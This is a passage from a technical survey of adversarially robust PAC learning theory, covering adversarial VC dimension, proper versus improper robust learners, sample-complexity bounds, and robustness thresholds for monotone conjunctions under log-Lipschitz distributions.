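*PAC-learning in the presence of adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018) reduces robust learning to a familiar kind of counting problem. It replaces each hypothesis h with a corrupted version that has three possible outputs. On an input x, the corrupted version outputs 0 or 1 if h gives that label to every point in the perturbation set of x. Otherwise it outputs a special symbol that always counts as wrong. The ordinary error of the corrupted version equals the robust risk of h.

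The adversarial VC dimension is the largest number of labelled examples on which the corrupted hypotheses can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers. If this dimension is v, on the order of (v log(v/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough for agnostic robust learning. The learner outputs a function in the class with the fewest robust errors on the sample, a procedure called robust empirical risk minimization (robust ERM). Adversarial training, the standard defense for neural networks, is a practical approximation to robust ERM.

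Halfspaces on n real-valued features have an adversarial VC dimension of n + 1, the same as their ordinary VC dimension, if the adversary can move each input by at most a fixed distance ρ in any of the usual norms. A halfspace is robustly right on an example if the example lies on the correct side of the hyperplane and more than ρ away from it. The adversary only raises the required distance from 0 to ρ, so the hyperplane's n + 1 coefficients limit the possible patterns of right and wrong classifications as before. If the adversary can change some features without limit, the dimension falls by one for each such feature. With ten features, three of which the adversary can change without limit, it is 8 instead of 11.

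For other classes the adversarial VC dimension can be far larger than the ordinary one. Consider the points of the plane with whole-number coordinates, and let each hypothesis label one special point 1 and all other points 0. This class has VC dimension 1, because no hypothesis gives label 1 to two points. The adversary may change each coordinate by at most 1. On the examples (−1, 1) and (1, −1), both with label 0, four of the hypotheses produce all four patterns:

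| Special point | On (−1, 1) | On (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | wrong | wrong |
| (0, 1) | wrong | right |
| (1, 0) | right | wrong |
| (1, 1) | right | right |

The same construction in v dimensions gives an adversarial VC dimension of at least v, while the ordinary one stays at 1.

The adversarial VC dimension only gives an upper bound on the number of examples needed, so this doesn't prove that the class is hard to learn. Cullina and colleagues point out that it can be learned without any data. For instance, the learner can pick the special point at random from thousands of widely spaced ones, since few of them can be near much of the data. They left open whether an adversary could ever increase the number of examples needed.

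### A class that defeats every proper learner

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, constructed a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly from any number of examples, even though learning it without robustness takes only a few.

A small version has six inputs whose perturbation sets do not overlap. Each hypothesis outputs 0 at two flaws and 1 everywhere else. The two flaws lie in the perturbation sets of two different inputs, and neither is one of the six inputs. There is one hypothesis for each of the 15 pairs of inputs. The VC dimension is 1, because labelling two points in all four ways would require two hypotheses that output 0 on the first point, and no two hypotheses share a flaw.

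Now suppose that only four of the six inputs ever occur, each with probability 1/4 and always with label 1. The hypothesis whose flaws are near the two unused inputs has zero robust risk. A proper learner with two training examples has seen at most two of the four inputs in use. If it has seen two different ones, it should choose a hypothesis whose flaws are near two of the remaining four inputs. Two of those four are also in use, so on average one of the two flaws will be near an input in use, and the expected robust risk is 1/4.

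The general version has 3m inputs, of which 2m are in use, and each hypothesis has m flaws. For any proper learner given m examples, the inputs in use can be chosen so that the learner has at least a 1/7 chance of outputting a hypothesis with robust risk above 1/8. To cover learners with any number of examples, Montasser and colleagues combine the constructions for all m into a single class, which still has VC dimension 1.

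In the six-input class, an improper learner can output the majority vote of any three hypotheses, even though that vote isn't a member of the class. No point is a flaw of more than one of the three, so the vote is 1 everywhere. This is better than anything a proper learner can find from the data.

### Inflation, boosting and compression

Voting also works in general. The same 2019 paper proves that an improper learner can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension d, for any choice of perturbation sets. In the realizable setting, the algorithm has four steps:

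1. Run robust ERM on every small subset of the training examples, of a size proportional to d. The outputs are the candidates.
2. Inflate each training example into all of its perturbations, with the same label. There may be infinitely many, so group together the perturbations on which all candidates give the same answers, and keep one from each group.
3. Give every remaining point a weight, and find a candidate that is wrong on less than a third of the total weight. Increase the weights of the points it gets wrong, relative to the others, and repeat. This is boosting. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the chosen candidates are right on each point, so their majority vote is right on every perturbation of every training example.
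4. Thin out the chosen candidates at random until only a small committee is left whose majority vote is still right on all these points.

Step 3 needs a candidate with weighted error below 1/3 for every possible weighting of the inflated points. Ordinary PAC theory guarantees a small set of inflated points such that any function in the class that fits them has weighted error below 1/3. Each of these points is a perturbation of a training example. Robust ERM on those training examples returns a function that is correct on all their perturbations, so it fits the small set. This function is one of the candidates.

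The vote makes no robust errors on the training data, but why should it do well on new inputs? The argument uses compression. A small subset of the examples determines each committee member, so some number k of the m examples determines the whole vote. The other m − k examples then serve as a test, which the vote passed without a robust error. After allowing for all the ways to choose the k examples, the robust risk is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

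(k ln m + ln(1/δ))/(m − k).

With k = 100, m = 10,000 and 99% confidence, this is about 9%.

The weak point of the bound is the size of the committee. Its vote has to stay close to the full vote on all inputs at once, and the size this takes depends on the dual VC dimension d*. This is the VC dimension with the roles of inputs and hypotheses exchanged, or the largest number of hypotheses on which the inputs can produce every pattern of answers. The number k is proportional to d · d*, and the sample complexity is on the order of

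(d·d*/ε) · log(d·d*/ε) + (1/ε) · log(1/δ).

For halfspaces, the dual VC dimension d* is about as large as the VC dimension d, but for some classes it reaches 2^(d+1) − 1, which is 2,047 when d = 10. The general bound is therefore exponential in d.

In the agnostic setting, the learner finds the largest part of the sample that some function in the class fits robustly, then applies boosting to it. The number of examples needed grows roughly as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

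### Does robustness cost extra data?

Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, cite the 2018 and 2019 papers for the view that there is "essentially no statistical separation" between robust and ordinary learning. That was right for halfspaces, and right in general about whether a finite amount of data is enough. But nobody had proved in general that the two need similar amounts of data. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) still describes the known bounds as exponential in the VC dimension.

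In 2026, two independent papers, Montasser's *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* and Hanneke and Shaeiri's *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough in the realizable setting for any perturbation sets. Ordinary learning needs the same number in the worst case, up to a constant factor. Hanneke and Shaeiri also matched the ordinary rate in the agnostic setting, (d + log(1/δ))/ε², while Montasser's bound there has additional logarithmic factors.

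Both papers use bagging, an old method that trains many classifiers on random parts of the sample and combines their predictions by vote. In Hanneke and Shaeiri's version, the learner runs robust ERM on each of the 2ᵐ subsets of the m training examples and takes the majority vote. The core of the proof is less than two pages long.

Suppose we leave out one example at a time, train the vote on the others, and use it to classify every perturbation of the left-out example. Let q be the number of left-out examples for which the vote misclassifies at least one perturbation. For each of these examples, we pick one misclassified perturbation.

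- For each failure, at least half of the hypotheses trained without that example are wrong on the chosen perturbation. Half of all subsets omit the example, so at least a quarter of all subsets produce a hypothesis that is wrong there.
- The average hypothesis is therefore wrong on at least q/4 of the chosen perturbations. It follows that at least 1/16 of the subsets produce hypotheses that are wrong on q/5 of them or more.
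- A class of VC dimension d can produce at most (eq/d)ᵈ different patterns of errors on q points (for q ≥ d, with e ≈ 2.718). So at least one subset in 16(eq/d)ᵈ produces the same pattern, with at least q/5 errors.
- Robust ERM is always right on the perturbations of the examples it was trained on. Every subset that produces this pattern must therefore omit all of the q/5 or more examples concerned, and at most one subset in 2^(q/5) does so.

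Together these steps give 2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/d)ᵈ, which is false when q is larger than 60d. So the vote fails on at most 60d of the m left-out examples. A new test input is statistically no different from a left-out example, so the expected robust risk is at most 60d/m after training on m − 1 examples. For d = 10, about 60,000 examples bring this bound down to 1%. A further round of averaging turns it into a bound that holds with high probability.

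The dual VC dimension d* still affects how much computation is needed. Training on all 2ᵐ subsets is infeasible, and although a random selection of them is enough, the number needed is roughly proportional to d*. Montasser proved that this is unavoidable for learners that rely on robust ERM. For every d there are classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which a learner that runs robust ERM fewer than d* times has at least a one in three chance of a robust risk above 1/5, however much data it has. In ordinary learning, three runs of the non-robust procedure are enough. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed in *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* that a learner without a procedure for robust ERM can still learn robustly by repeatedly calling an ordinary learning algorithm for the class. The number of calls grows with the logarithm of the number of perturbations per example,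 and this growth is also unavoidable.

So the common summary now holds for improper learners, if it compares worst cases over all distributions. On a particular distribution, robust learning can still take many more examples than ordinary learning. Montasser and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Schmidt and colleagues on data from two overlapping Gaussian clouds in n dimensions. A constant number of examples is enough for ordinary accuracy, whatever n is, but robust accuracy takes at least on the order of √n/log n examples. This is consistent with the theorem because the worst case for halfspaces is on the order of n examples with or without an adversary, and ordinary learning on these clouds is much easier than its worst case.

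### When a proper learner is enough

Proper learning is simpler because it runs robust ERM only once and outputs a single function from the class. It works whenever the adversarial VC dimension is finite, as it is for halfspaces.

Proper learning also works if each perturbation set contains at most a fixed number k of inputs. Montasser cites a bound for this case of d log(k)/ε examples, up to smaller factors. The bound applies to the boolean hypercube, where ln k is about 12 if the adversary can flip up to three of 100 bits. The class that no proper learner can learn depends on perturbation sets with an unlimited number of points, because each hypothesis must have its own flaws. Improper learners never need the factor log k, but the same construction shows that proper learners sometimes do.

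Hanneke and Shaeiri give another condition, which depends only on the class, namely that its projection number p is finite. The projection number is the smallest p, starting from 2, such that for any finite collection of hypotheses from the class, some function in the class matches their majority vote wherever fewer than one in p of them differ from it. A proper learner then needs on the order of (p·d·log p + log(1/δ))/ε examples.

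In the six-input class, the majority vote of all 15 hypotheses is 1 everywhere, and at most one hypothesis differs from that vote at any point. No function in the class is 1 everywhere, so p is at least 15. As the construction grows, p grows without limit.

### A graph of possible datasets

Finite VC dimension is sufficient for robust learning but not necessary. The class of all functions on an infinite set of inputs, for instance, has infinite VC dimension. But if the adversary can replace any input with any other, only the two constant functions can have zero robust risk, and one labeled example shows which of them is right. A stronger adversary can make the learner's task easier because it also raises the robust risk of the functions the learner is compared with.

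The exact condition therefore has to account for both the class and the perturbation sets. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022) found such a condition in *Adversarially Robust Learning*. They construct the global one-inclusion graph, in which each node is a dataset of n labelled examples that some function in the class fits robustly. An edge joins two datasets if they have n − 1 examples in common and their remaining examples have different labels but share a perturbation z. A learner that has seen only the n − 1 common examples and has to classify z cannot tell which of the two datasets z came from.

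Here is a small case. The inputs a₁ and a₂ always have label 1, and b₁ and b₂ always have label 0. The adversary can turn either a₁ or b₁ into z₁, and either a₂ or b₂ into z₂. The class contains four functions, one for each way to label z₁ and z₂. (The adversary can also turn z₁ into a₁ or b₁, and likewise for z₂. No function is robust on z₁ or z₂ themselves, so they never occur in a dataset.)

For n = 2, the datasets {a₁, a₂}, {a₁, b₂}, {b₁, b₂} and {b₁, a₂} form a square with four edges. Datasets that contain the same example twice have no edges, and {a₁, b₁} is not a node because z₁ would need both labels. To turn the graph into a learner, we give each edge a direction, and the learner answers with the label at the end to which the edge points. The table compares two ways of doing this:

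| Training example | Input to classify | Possible datasets | Edges in a cycle | Always answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | z₂ | {a₁, a₂} or {a₁, b₂} | 1 | 1 |
| b₁ | z₂ | {b₁, a₂} or {b₁, b₂} | 0 | 1 |
| a₂ | z₁ | {a₁, a₂} or {b₁, a₂} | 0 | 1 |
| b₂ | z₁ | {a₁, b₂} or {b₁, b₂} | 1 | 1 |

When an example is left out of a dataset, the learner gets it wrong if the example's edge points away from that dataset. If the learner always answers 1, both edges at {b₁, b₂} point away from it, so the learner gets both examples wrong. If the edges all point the same way around the cycle, each dataset has one outgoing edge, so the learner gets one of its two examples wrong. No other choice has a lower maximum, because every edge must point away from some dataset. In general, the learner's expected robust risk after n − 1 examples is at most the largest number of such mistakes in any dataset, divided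 by n.

Montasser and colleagues define the dimension D as the largest n for which some finite part of the graph, however we direct its edges, contains a dataset in which at least a third of the examples cause mistakes. In the small case, D is 3. A dataset of three examples has to use z₁ or z₂ twice, and the repetition settles that example's label, so only the remaining example can cause a mistake. One mistake in three examples is just enough to meet the condition, and one in four is too few.

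A class is robustly learnable exactly when D is finite, and the number of examples needed is on the order of D/ε, up to a squared logarithmic factor. The learner that directs the edges in the best way is also close to optimal, since with 2n − 1 examples its worst-case expected risk is at most four times that of any other learner with n examples.

This learner has to know the perturbation sets of inputs it has never seen. Suppose there are infinitely many triples like a₁, b₁ and z₁, and the adversary can reach each z from only one of its two neighbors. The graph then has no edges, and a learner that knows all the perturbation sets needs no training data. But a learner that knows only the perturbation sets of its training examples has to guess on the other triples. For any sample size, there are perturbation sets for which its expected robust risk is at least 1/6. Adversarial training and the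 2019 boosting algorithm both have this limitation. The guarantees for finite VC dimension do not cover this class because its VC dimension is infinite.

The graph can be infinite, which makes D hard to work with. Montasser has shown that D is at most a constant times the VC dimension, as the 2022 paper conjectured. That paper also proposed a simpler measure, the largest n for which some finite part of the graph gives every example in every dataset at least one edge. This measure is 2 in the small case, because of the square, and equals the VC dimension when there is no adversary. Using it would avoid having to consider every possible direction of the edges, but Hanneke and Shaeiri list as an open question whether it determines the number of examples needed.

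### What unlabelled data can replace

In the small case above, the learner does not need the training labels, because every function in the class gives a₁ label 1 and b₁ label 0. It needs to know only which inputs occur. With k triples instead of two, a lower bound from the 2019 paper implies that any learner needs at least on the order of k/ε examples, but none of them needs a label. The class on which proper learners fail is similar. All its data have label 1, and the learner lacks a list of the inputs in use, which unlabelled data would supply.

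Unlabelled data can also help when labels do matter. The learner can train an ordinary classifier on a few labelled examples, use it to label a large unlabelled sample, and then run an agnostic robust learner on that sample. If the first classifier has ordinary error ε and the robust learner comes within ε of the best function on the new labels, the final robust risk is within 3ε of the lowest in the class. The other 2ε comes from the wrong labels, which can make the best function's risk look ε higher than it is and the output's risk look ε lower. On the two Gaussian clouds, a constant number of labels is enough to train the first classifier, and the remaining examples can be unlabelled.

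The 2019 paper also considers the largest number of inputs whose entire perturbation sets the class can label in every combination. The number of labels needed is at least on the order of this quantity. In the example with k triples, the quantity is zero. Montasser and colleagues also construct a class for which it is zero but no finite number of examples is enough, with or without labels.

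## Monotone conjunctions and the logarithmic limit on the adversary

Under the exact-in-the-ball definition, the number of examples a learner needs can depend on how far the adversary can change an input, unlike the general sample-size bounds under the constant-in-the-ball definition. This is true even when all strings are equally likely and the target is a monotone conjunction, one of the simplest kinds of rule. In 2022, Gourdeau and colleagues proved that the number of examples needed in this case grows exponentially with the number of bits the adversary may flip. Their 2019 paper had already shown that a polynomial number of examples is enough if the adversary can flip on the order of log n bits of an n-bit input, but not if the number of flips grows faster than that.

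The difficulty depends on the length of the conjunction. The elimination algorithm learns only from positive examples (those with label 1), and its hypothesis can be wrong only on strings that the target labels 1. To cause an error, an adversary must reach one of these strings, which takes at least one flip for every target variable that is 0 in the input. The table shows how often six flips are enough to reach one when all strings are equally likely.

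| Variables in the target | Strings with label 1 | Inputs from which six flips can reach label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 16 | all |
| 12 | 1 in 4,096 | 61% |
| 24 | 1 in 17 million | 1.1% |
| 60 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 20 billion |

With a conjunction of 4 variables, positive examples are so common that the learner soon finds the target exactly. With 60 variables, the learner will in practice never see a positive example, but the adversary will almost never be able to produce one either. Robust learning is hard at lengths in between, such as 12 variables, where the learner has to wait for thousands of examples to see a positive one but the adversary can turn most inputs into one. The lower bound uses conjunctions of this kind, with twice as many variables as the adversary has flips.

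### Two conjunctions that look like the constant 0

The theorem shows that for any constant κ below 2 and any large enough budget ρ of at most n/4, robustly learning monotone conjunctions under the uniform distribution takes at least 2^(κρ) examples.

Let c₁ be the conjunction of the first 2ρ variables and c₂ the conjunction of the next 2ρ. They have no variable in common. Each of them labels a random string 1 with probability 2^(−2ρ), independently of the other, so the probability that both label all m training examples 0 is

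(1 − 2^(−2ρ))^(2m).

Take ρ = 6, so that each conjunction has 12 variables, and κ = 1.7. Then 2^(κρ) is about 1,176. The probability that none of 1,176 examples is positive for either conjunction is (1 − 1/4096)^2352, or about 0.56. When this happens, the learner sees the same 1,176 strings, all labelled 0, whether the target is c₁ or c₂.

The probability stays above one half up to about 0.35 · 4^ρ examples. That is why κ has to be below 2 and ρ has to be large enough that 2^(κρ) is less than 0.35 · 4^ρ. A budget of ρ = 2 is enough when κ = 1, but the budget has to be at least 6 when κ = 1.7 and at least 16 when κ = 1.9.

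The two conjunctions look alike on the sample, but an adversary can easily separate them. A random string has at least ρ ones among the 2ρ variables of c₂ with probability at least 1/2. The adversary can then turn the remaining zeros there into ones, which takes at most ρ flips and makes c₂ equal to 1. These flips do not touch the variables of c₁, which almost always stays 0. So the robust risk of c₁ against c₂ is at least

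(1 − 2^(−2ρ))/2,

which is just under one half. This is all that the published proof needs. The adversary can also aim to satisfy c₁ instead of c₂, and if we count both options, the risk is always above 3/4. For ρ = 6 it is about 0.85.

The rest follows from the triangle inequality, as it did for the two dictators. If a fair coin decides which conjunction is the target, the learner's expected robust risk is at least half the risk of c₁ against c₂, multiplied by the probability that the sample is uninformative. For ρ = 6 and 1,176 examples, this lower bound is 0.56 × 0.85/2, or about 0.24. A learner that achieved a robust risk of 0.1 with 90% confidence would have an expected robust risk of at most 0.19, so 1,176 examples are too few to achieve this. Without an adversary, 717 examples are enough for the same accuracy and confidence on 100 bits.

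The argument holds even if the learner has unlimited computing power and h is not a conjunction. It therefore applies to every class that contains the monotone conjunctions, including decision lists and halfspaces. Gourdeau and colleagues also point out that the VC dimension can't be used to show that a class is robustly learnable in this setting, because the VC dimension of monotone conjunctions does not depend on ρ, while the number of examples needed to learn them robustly grows exponentially with ρ.

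The bound depends on long targets, however. If the learner knows that the target contains at most five of 100 variables, 443 examples from the uniform distribution are enough for the elimination algorithm to find it exactly with 90% confidence. A hypothesis that equals the target everywhere is safe from every adversary. A larger budget makes learning harder only because it lets the adversary exploit errors on longer conjunctions.

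### Budgets that grow faster than log n

Whether 2^(κρ) examples are too many depends on how ρ compares with the input size n. If ρ = log n, with the logarithm to base 2, then 2^(κρ) = n^κ, which is polynomial. If ρ = 5 log n, the bound is n^(5κ), which is much larger but still polynomial. If ρ = (log n)², the bound is n^(κ log n), whose exponent increases with n, so no polynomial number of examples is enough for all n. The same is true for any budget that grows faster than every constant multiple of log n, which theorists write as ω(log n).

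The proof assumes that the adversary's budget is at most n/4, since otherwise the two conjunctions would not fit into n variables. A larger budget can't help the learner, because every attack possible with n/4 flips is still possible, so the number of examples needed remains exponential in n.

The 2019 paper by Gourdeau and colleagues proved the result for an adversary that can flip ω(log n) bits, but did not give the explicit dependence on ρ. The later version does, and it also applies to small budgets. Ordinary learning of conjunctions takes a number of examples proportional to n. Gourdeau notes that the robust lower bound grows faster than this once the adversary can flip more than about half of log n bits, which is about 10 flips when n is a million.

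### Distributions without sharp jumps

The positive result covers many more distributions than the uniform one. A distribution D on bit strings is α-log-Lipschitz if

|log D(x) − log D(x′)| ≤ log α

for every pair of strings x and x′ that differ in exactly one bit. This is the earlier condition that flipping one bit changes a string's probability by at most a factor of α. The constant α is at least 1 and must not depend on n. Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade introduced these distributions in 2013, in work on learners that can ask for the labels of points near their training examples.

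Here are three examples from Gourdeau's thesis:

- The uniform distribution has α = 1, because all strings are equally likely.
- If the bits are independent, and each is 1 with a probability between 1/(1 + α) and α/(1 + α), the distribution is α-log-Lipschitz. For α = 9, these limits are 10% and 90%.
- The bits may also depend on each other. Let x₁ be a fair coin flip, let x₂ equal x₁ with probability r (where r is between 1/2 and 1), and let all other bits be fair coin flips. Then α = r/(1 − r). If the first two bits agree 90% of the time, α is 9, and if they agree 99.9% of the time, it is 999.

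In the last example, α grows without limit as r approaches 1. At r = 1, the second bit is a copy of the first, as in the example where every learner of dictators fails. The distribution is then not log-Lipschitz for any α, because a log-Lipschitz distribution must give every string a positive probability.

The proof uses three properties of these distributions. To state them, let q = 1/(1 + α), so that q is 1/2 for the uniform distribution and 1/10 for α = 9.

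The first is that each bit takes each of its two values with probability at least q. To see this, we pair every string in which the bit is 1 with the string obtained by flipping that bit. The probabilities within each pair differ by a factor of at most α, so the probability that the bit is 1 is at most α times the probability that it is 0, and vice versa.

The second property is that the first still holds when we know some of the other bits. If we fix some bits, the distribution of the remaining ones is again α-log-Lipschitz with the same α, so whatever the first ten bits are, the eleventh is 1 with a probability between q and 1 − q.

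The third follows from applying the second repeatedly. Any particular pattern on k bits has probability at least qᵏ and at most (1 − q)ᵏ.

The log-Lipschitz condition is restrictive in practice. By the first property, a word that occurs in only one email in a thousand forces α to be at least 999. Most words are rarer than that, so a spam filter's data are log-Lipschitz only for a very large α, if at all. A large α does not affect whether the number of examples is polynomial, since α counts as a constant, but it has an enormous effect on the actual number.

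### The guarantee for budgets of order log n

Gourdeau and colleagues proved that the ordinary elimination algorithm is a robust learner of monotone conjunctions under log-Lipschitz distributions if the adversary's budget is at most a constant multiple of log n. The algorithm needs no change to handle the adversary except a larger sample, and it still runs in polynomial time. The proof treats short and long target conjunctions separately.

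**Short targets.** Let l be the number of variables in the target c. The algorithm deletes a superfluous variable as soon as it sees an example in which that variable is 0 and all l variables of the target are 1. This is a pattern on l + 1 bits, so each example shows it with probability at least q^(l+1). The probability that the variable survives all m examples is at most

(1 − q^(l+1))ᵐ ≤ e^(−m·q^(l+1)).

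If m is at least (ln n + ln(1/δ))/q^(l+1), this is at most δ/n. There are at most n superfluous variables, so with probability at least 1 − δ the algorithm deletes all of them and outputs the target. The robust risk is then 0 for any budget.

When l is at most a constant multiple of log n, 1/q^(l+1) is at most polynomial in n. For longer targets, this approach fails because positive examples become too rare.

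**Long targets.** Now the learner may never find the target, but it doesn't have to. The hypothesis can be wrong only on strings that satisfy the target, so it is enough to show that the adversary can rarely reach one. Suppose that

l ≥ 2ρ/q and l ≥ (8/q²) · ln(1/ε).

The claim is that a random input is within ρ flips of satisfying the target with probability at most ε.

Each of the target's variables is 0 with probability at least q, so an input has on average at least ql zeros among them, which is at least twice the adversary's budget. The proof must also show that the number of zeros rarely falls far below its average. Bits from a log-Lipschitz distribution can depend on each other, so the proof goes through them one at a time instead of using a standard inequality for sums of independent variables.

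After each of the first k target variables, let

Z_k = (number of ones so far) − k(1 − q).

Whatever the earlier bits were, the next one is 1 with probability at most 1 − q, so the expected value of Z after the next bit is no higher than its present value. A sequence with this property is called a supermartingale. A standard example is the money held by a gambler who may change strategy after every round but never plays a game with a positive expected gain. The gambler is unlikely to win a large amount in total.

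The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality says how unlikely. If no single step changes Z by more than 1, the probability that Z rises by t or more in l steps is at most

exp(−t²/(2l)).

For the adversary to succeed, at most ρ of the l variables may be 0, so there must be at least l − ρ ones. Z then ends at l − ρ − l(1 − q) = ql − ρ or higher. Since ρ is at most ql/2, this is a rise of at least ql/2, and its probability is at most

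exp(−(ql/2)²/(2l)) = exp(−q²l/8).

The second condition on l makes this at most ε, which proves the claim.

The hypothesis in the second case can differ greatly from the target. Suppose the data are uniform on 100 bits and the target has 60 variables. The learner sees no positive examples, so it keeps all 100 variables. Only one string satisfies its conjunction, while 2⁴⁰ strings, about a trillion, satisfy the target. But a typical input has about 30 zeros among the target's variables, so an adversary with six flips can't reach any of those strings. Low robust risk therefore does not require learning the target exactly, although it does for some other classes.

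### How large the sample has to be

The learner doesn't know the length of the target, so the sample must be large enough for the longest target that counts as short. The two conditions on l put the dividing line at

l₀ = max(2ρ/q, (8/q²) · ln(1/ε)),

and the sample size is

m = (ln n + ln(1/δ)) / q^(l₀+1).

This is polynomial in n and 1/ε, but large. Under the uniform distribution, with ρ = log n, the factor 1/q^(l₀) is the larger of n⁴ and about (1/ε)^22. For ε = 0.1, the dividing line l₀ is at least 73.7, so m is greater than 2^74.7, or 3 × 10²². With 100 bits and 90% confidence, the formula gives about 2 × 10²³ examples, more than anyone could collect.

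This number comes from the proof technique and is not a lower bound on what learning requires. Azuma–Hoeffding allows for dependent bits, so its bound is loose when the bits are independent fair coin flips. In that uniform case, we can calculate the distribution of the number of zeros exactly, since it is binomial. For a budget of six, a target with 19 variables is long enough, because an input has six or fewer zeros among 19 variables only 8.4% of the time. The learner then has to identify a target exactly only if it has 18 or fewer variables, which takes about 3.6 million examples.

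The next table repeats this calculation for other budgets and compares the results with the lower bound. It covers 100-bit inputs, the uniform distribution, a robust risk of 0.1 and 90% confidence.

| Flips allowed | Too few examples for any learner | Enough for the elimination algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3,540 |
| 4 | 88 | 113,200 |
| 6 | 1,419 | 3.63 million |
| 8 | 22,700 | 116 million |
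| 10 | 363,000 | 1.86 billion |

The columns are far apart, but the numbers in both increase quickly, and each additional flip multiplies the lower number by about four. A learner with a few million examples can handle six flips on these data, but 380 billion examples would be too few for 20 flips.

For log-Lipschitz distributions with a larger α, the formula gives much larger sample sizes. With α = 9 and ρ = log n, it is a polynomial of degree about 66 in n and over 1,800 in 1/ε. The degrees are this high partly because the proof assumes a different worst case for short and long targets. For short targets, it allows every target variable to be 1 only 10% of the time, which makes positive examples as rare as possible, while for long targets it allows as much as 90%, which makes positive strings as easy to reach as possible. No single distribution can do both to the same variables. The sample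 size actually needed for α = 9 may be much smaller, but the published lower bound covers only the uniform distribution, so it does not show how the sample size should depend on α, and it does not depend on ε either. Gourdeau and colleagues list lower bounds that include such parameters as a direction for further work.

### The robustness threshold

The two results together determine how strong an adversary can be. Gourdeau calls a budget function ρ(n) a robustness threshold for a concept class and a family of distributions if it satisfies two conditions:

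- Some algorithm robustly learns the class against an adversary with budget ρ(n), from a polynomial number of examples, under every distribution in the family.
- No algorithm does so when the budget is ω(ρ(n)), that is, when it grows faster than every constant multiple of ρ(n).

For monotone conjunctions under log-Lipschitz distributions, the robustness threshold is log n. The guarantee above proves the first condition. The lower bound proves the second, because the uniform distribution is log-Lipschitz, so an algorithm that fails on it also fails on the family. The threshold for the uniform distribution alone is also log n.

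A threshold fixes only the order of growth. By this definition, log n and 5 log n are both thresholds for monotone conjunctions, since a learner can handle either budget but not one of a higher order. The definition also ignores the degree of the polynomial. On 100 bits, log n is between six and seven, so an adversary who can flip 20 bits has a budget of about 3 log n. That adversary is asymptotically within the threshold, but the table shows that nobody could learn against it in practice.

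The threshold also depends on how the learner gets its data. The lower bound relies on positive examples being rare in a random sample. A learner that could ask for the label of any string could find the conjunction exactly with only n queries, so the adversary's budget would not matter.

### Bounds for more classes and stronger adversaries

*Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019; conference version 2020) proved exponential lower bounds for exact-in-the-ball risk a few months before the first paper by Gourdeau and colleagues. Its results cover many more learning problems than that paper's, but they require an adversary with a much larger budget.

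The first of two assumptions is that, for every order of magnitude down to about 2^(−n), the concept class contains a pair of functions that differ on roughly that share of inputs. Monotone conjunctions satisfy this under the uniform distribution. For example, x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃ and x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₄ differ on one string in 16, and adding another variable to both halves that share. Halfspaces also satisfy it, because two hyperplanes can be at any angle to each other.

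The second assumption is that the inputs come from a normal Lévy family. In these high-dimensional spaces, any set with at least half of the probability contains nearly all of it after a small expansion. The share of inputs more than b away from the original set is at most k₁ · exp(−k₂b²/n), for some constants k₁ and k₂. Examples include bit strings of length n under any product distribution with the Hamming distance, and Gaussian data in n dimensions with the Euclidean distance (scaled so that a typical input has length about n).

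The proof begins in the same way as the one for conjunctions. Given a learner that uses m examples, Diochnos and colleagues pick two functions that differ with a probability just below 1/(100m). With 99% probability, no training example falls where they differ, and the learner cannot tell which one is the target. For at least one of them, the learner then has a probability above 0.49 of outputting a hypothesis whose ordinary error is at least of order 1/m. The second half of the proof is different. It relies on the fact that in a normal Lévy family an adversary can magnify even a small error into a near-certain one, here with a budget of order √(n · ln m). So if the adversary has a budget of ρ, the learner needs at least

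2^(Ω(ρ²/n))

examples, where Ω stands for "at least a constant times".

For bit strings, this bound is weak until the adversary can flip about √n bits. With 10,000 bits and 100 flips, ρ²/n is only 1. Gourdeau and colleagues' bound has ρ itself in the exponent, and for the same numbers it is about 2^190. Diochnos and colleagues prove a superpolynomial lower bound against adversaries whose budget is √n times a power of log n. A learner needs a number of examples exponential in n to withstand every adversary whose budget grows more slowly than n.

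The difference comes from the shape of the error region. Diochnos and colleagues assume nothing about the region except its probability, so their bound must also hold for regions that are many flips away from most inputs, such as the set of strings with unusually many ones. On 10,000 bits, an adversary needs about 165 flips to reach such a set from half of all inputs if the set contains one string in 2,048. The strings on which two 12-variable conjunctions with no shared variables disagree make up about the same share of the hypercube, but an adversary can reach them from 85% of inputs with six flips, whatever the value of n.

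In other respects the bounds of Diochnos and colleagues are stronger. They rule out even a robust risk of 0.9 with 51% confidence, while the conjunction argument rules out only fairly small risks. The 0.9 result is for deterministic hypotheses, for which an adversary can find the exact points of failure. A classifier that guesses at random is right half the time, so for randomized hypotheses Diochnos and colleagues prove the same result with a risk of 0.49.

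They also show that if a class contains enough pairs of close functions, at least half of its functions are hard to learn, so the lower bound does not depend on one or two pathological targets. This holds for halfspaces through the origin with Gaussian data, because we can pair each halfspace with a slightly rotated copy, and the learner must do badly on at least one of the two.

The same method also applies to an adversary who removes a small fraction of the training examples, without changing or adding any, before carrying out an evasion attack. If the adversary removes every example on which the two functions differ, the learner cannot tell them apart, however large the sample. Removing a fraction as small as 1/n¹⁰ is enough to make learning impossible with any amount of data when the evasion budget is √n up to logarithmic factors.

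Diochnos and colleagues left open exactly how large an adversary's budget must be before a polynomial number of examples is no longer enough. For monotone conjunctions under the uniform distribution, any budget that grows faster than log n is large enough. The limit cannot be higher for larger classes, because they contain the same two conjunctions, but the elimination algorithm and its robustness proof apply only to conjunctions.

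## Parities, majorities, decision lists and decision trees

Monotone conjunctions have a threshold of log n because two long conjunctions can disagree on very few strings, yet an adversary can reach those strings from most inputs. The threshold is higher for classes in which any two different functions disagree on more strings. Gourdeau works out the threshold for several classes under exact-in-the-ball risk, with random examples and uniform or log-Lipschitz data.

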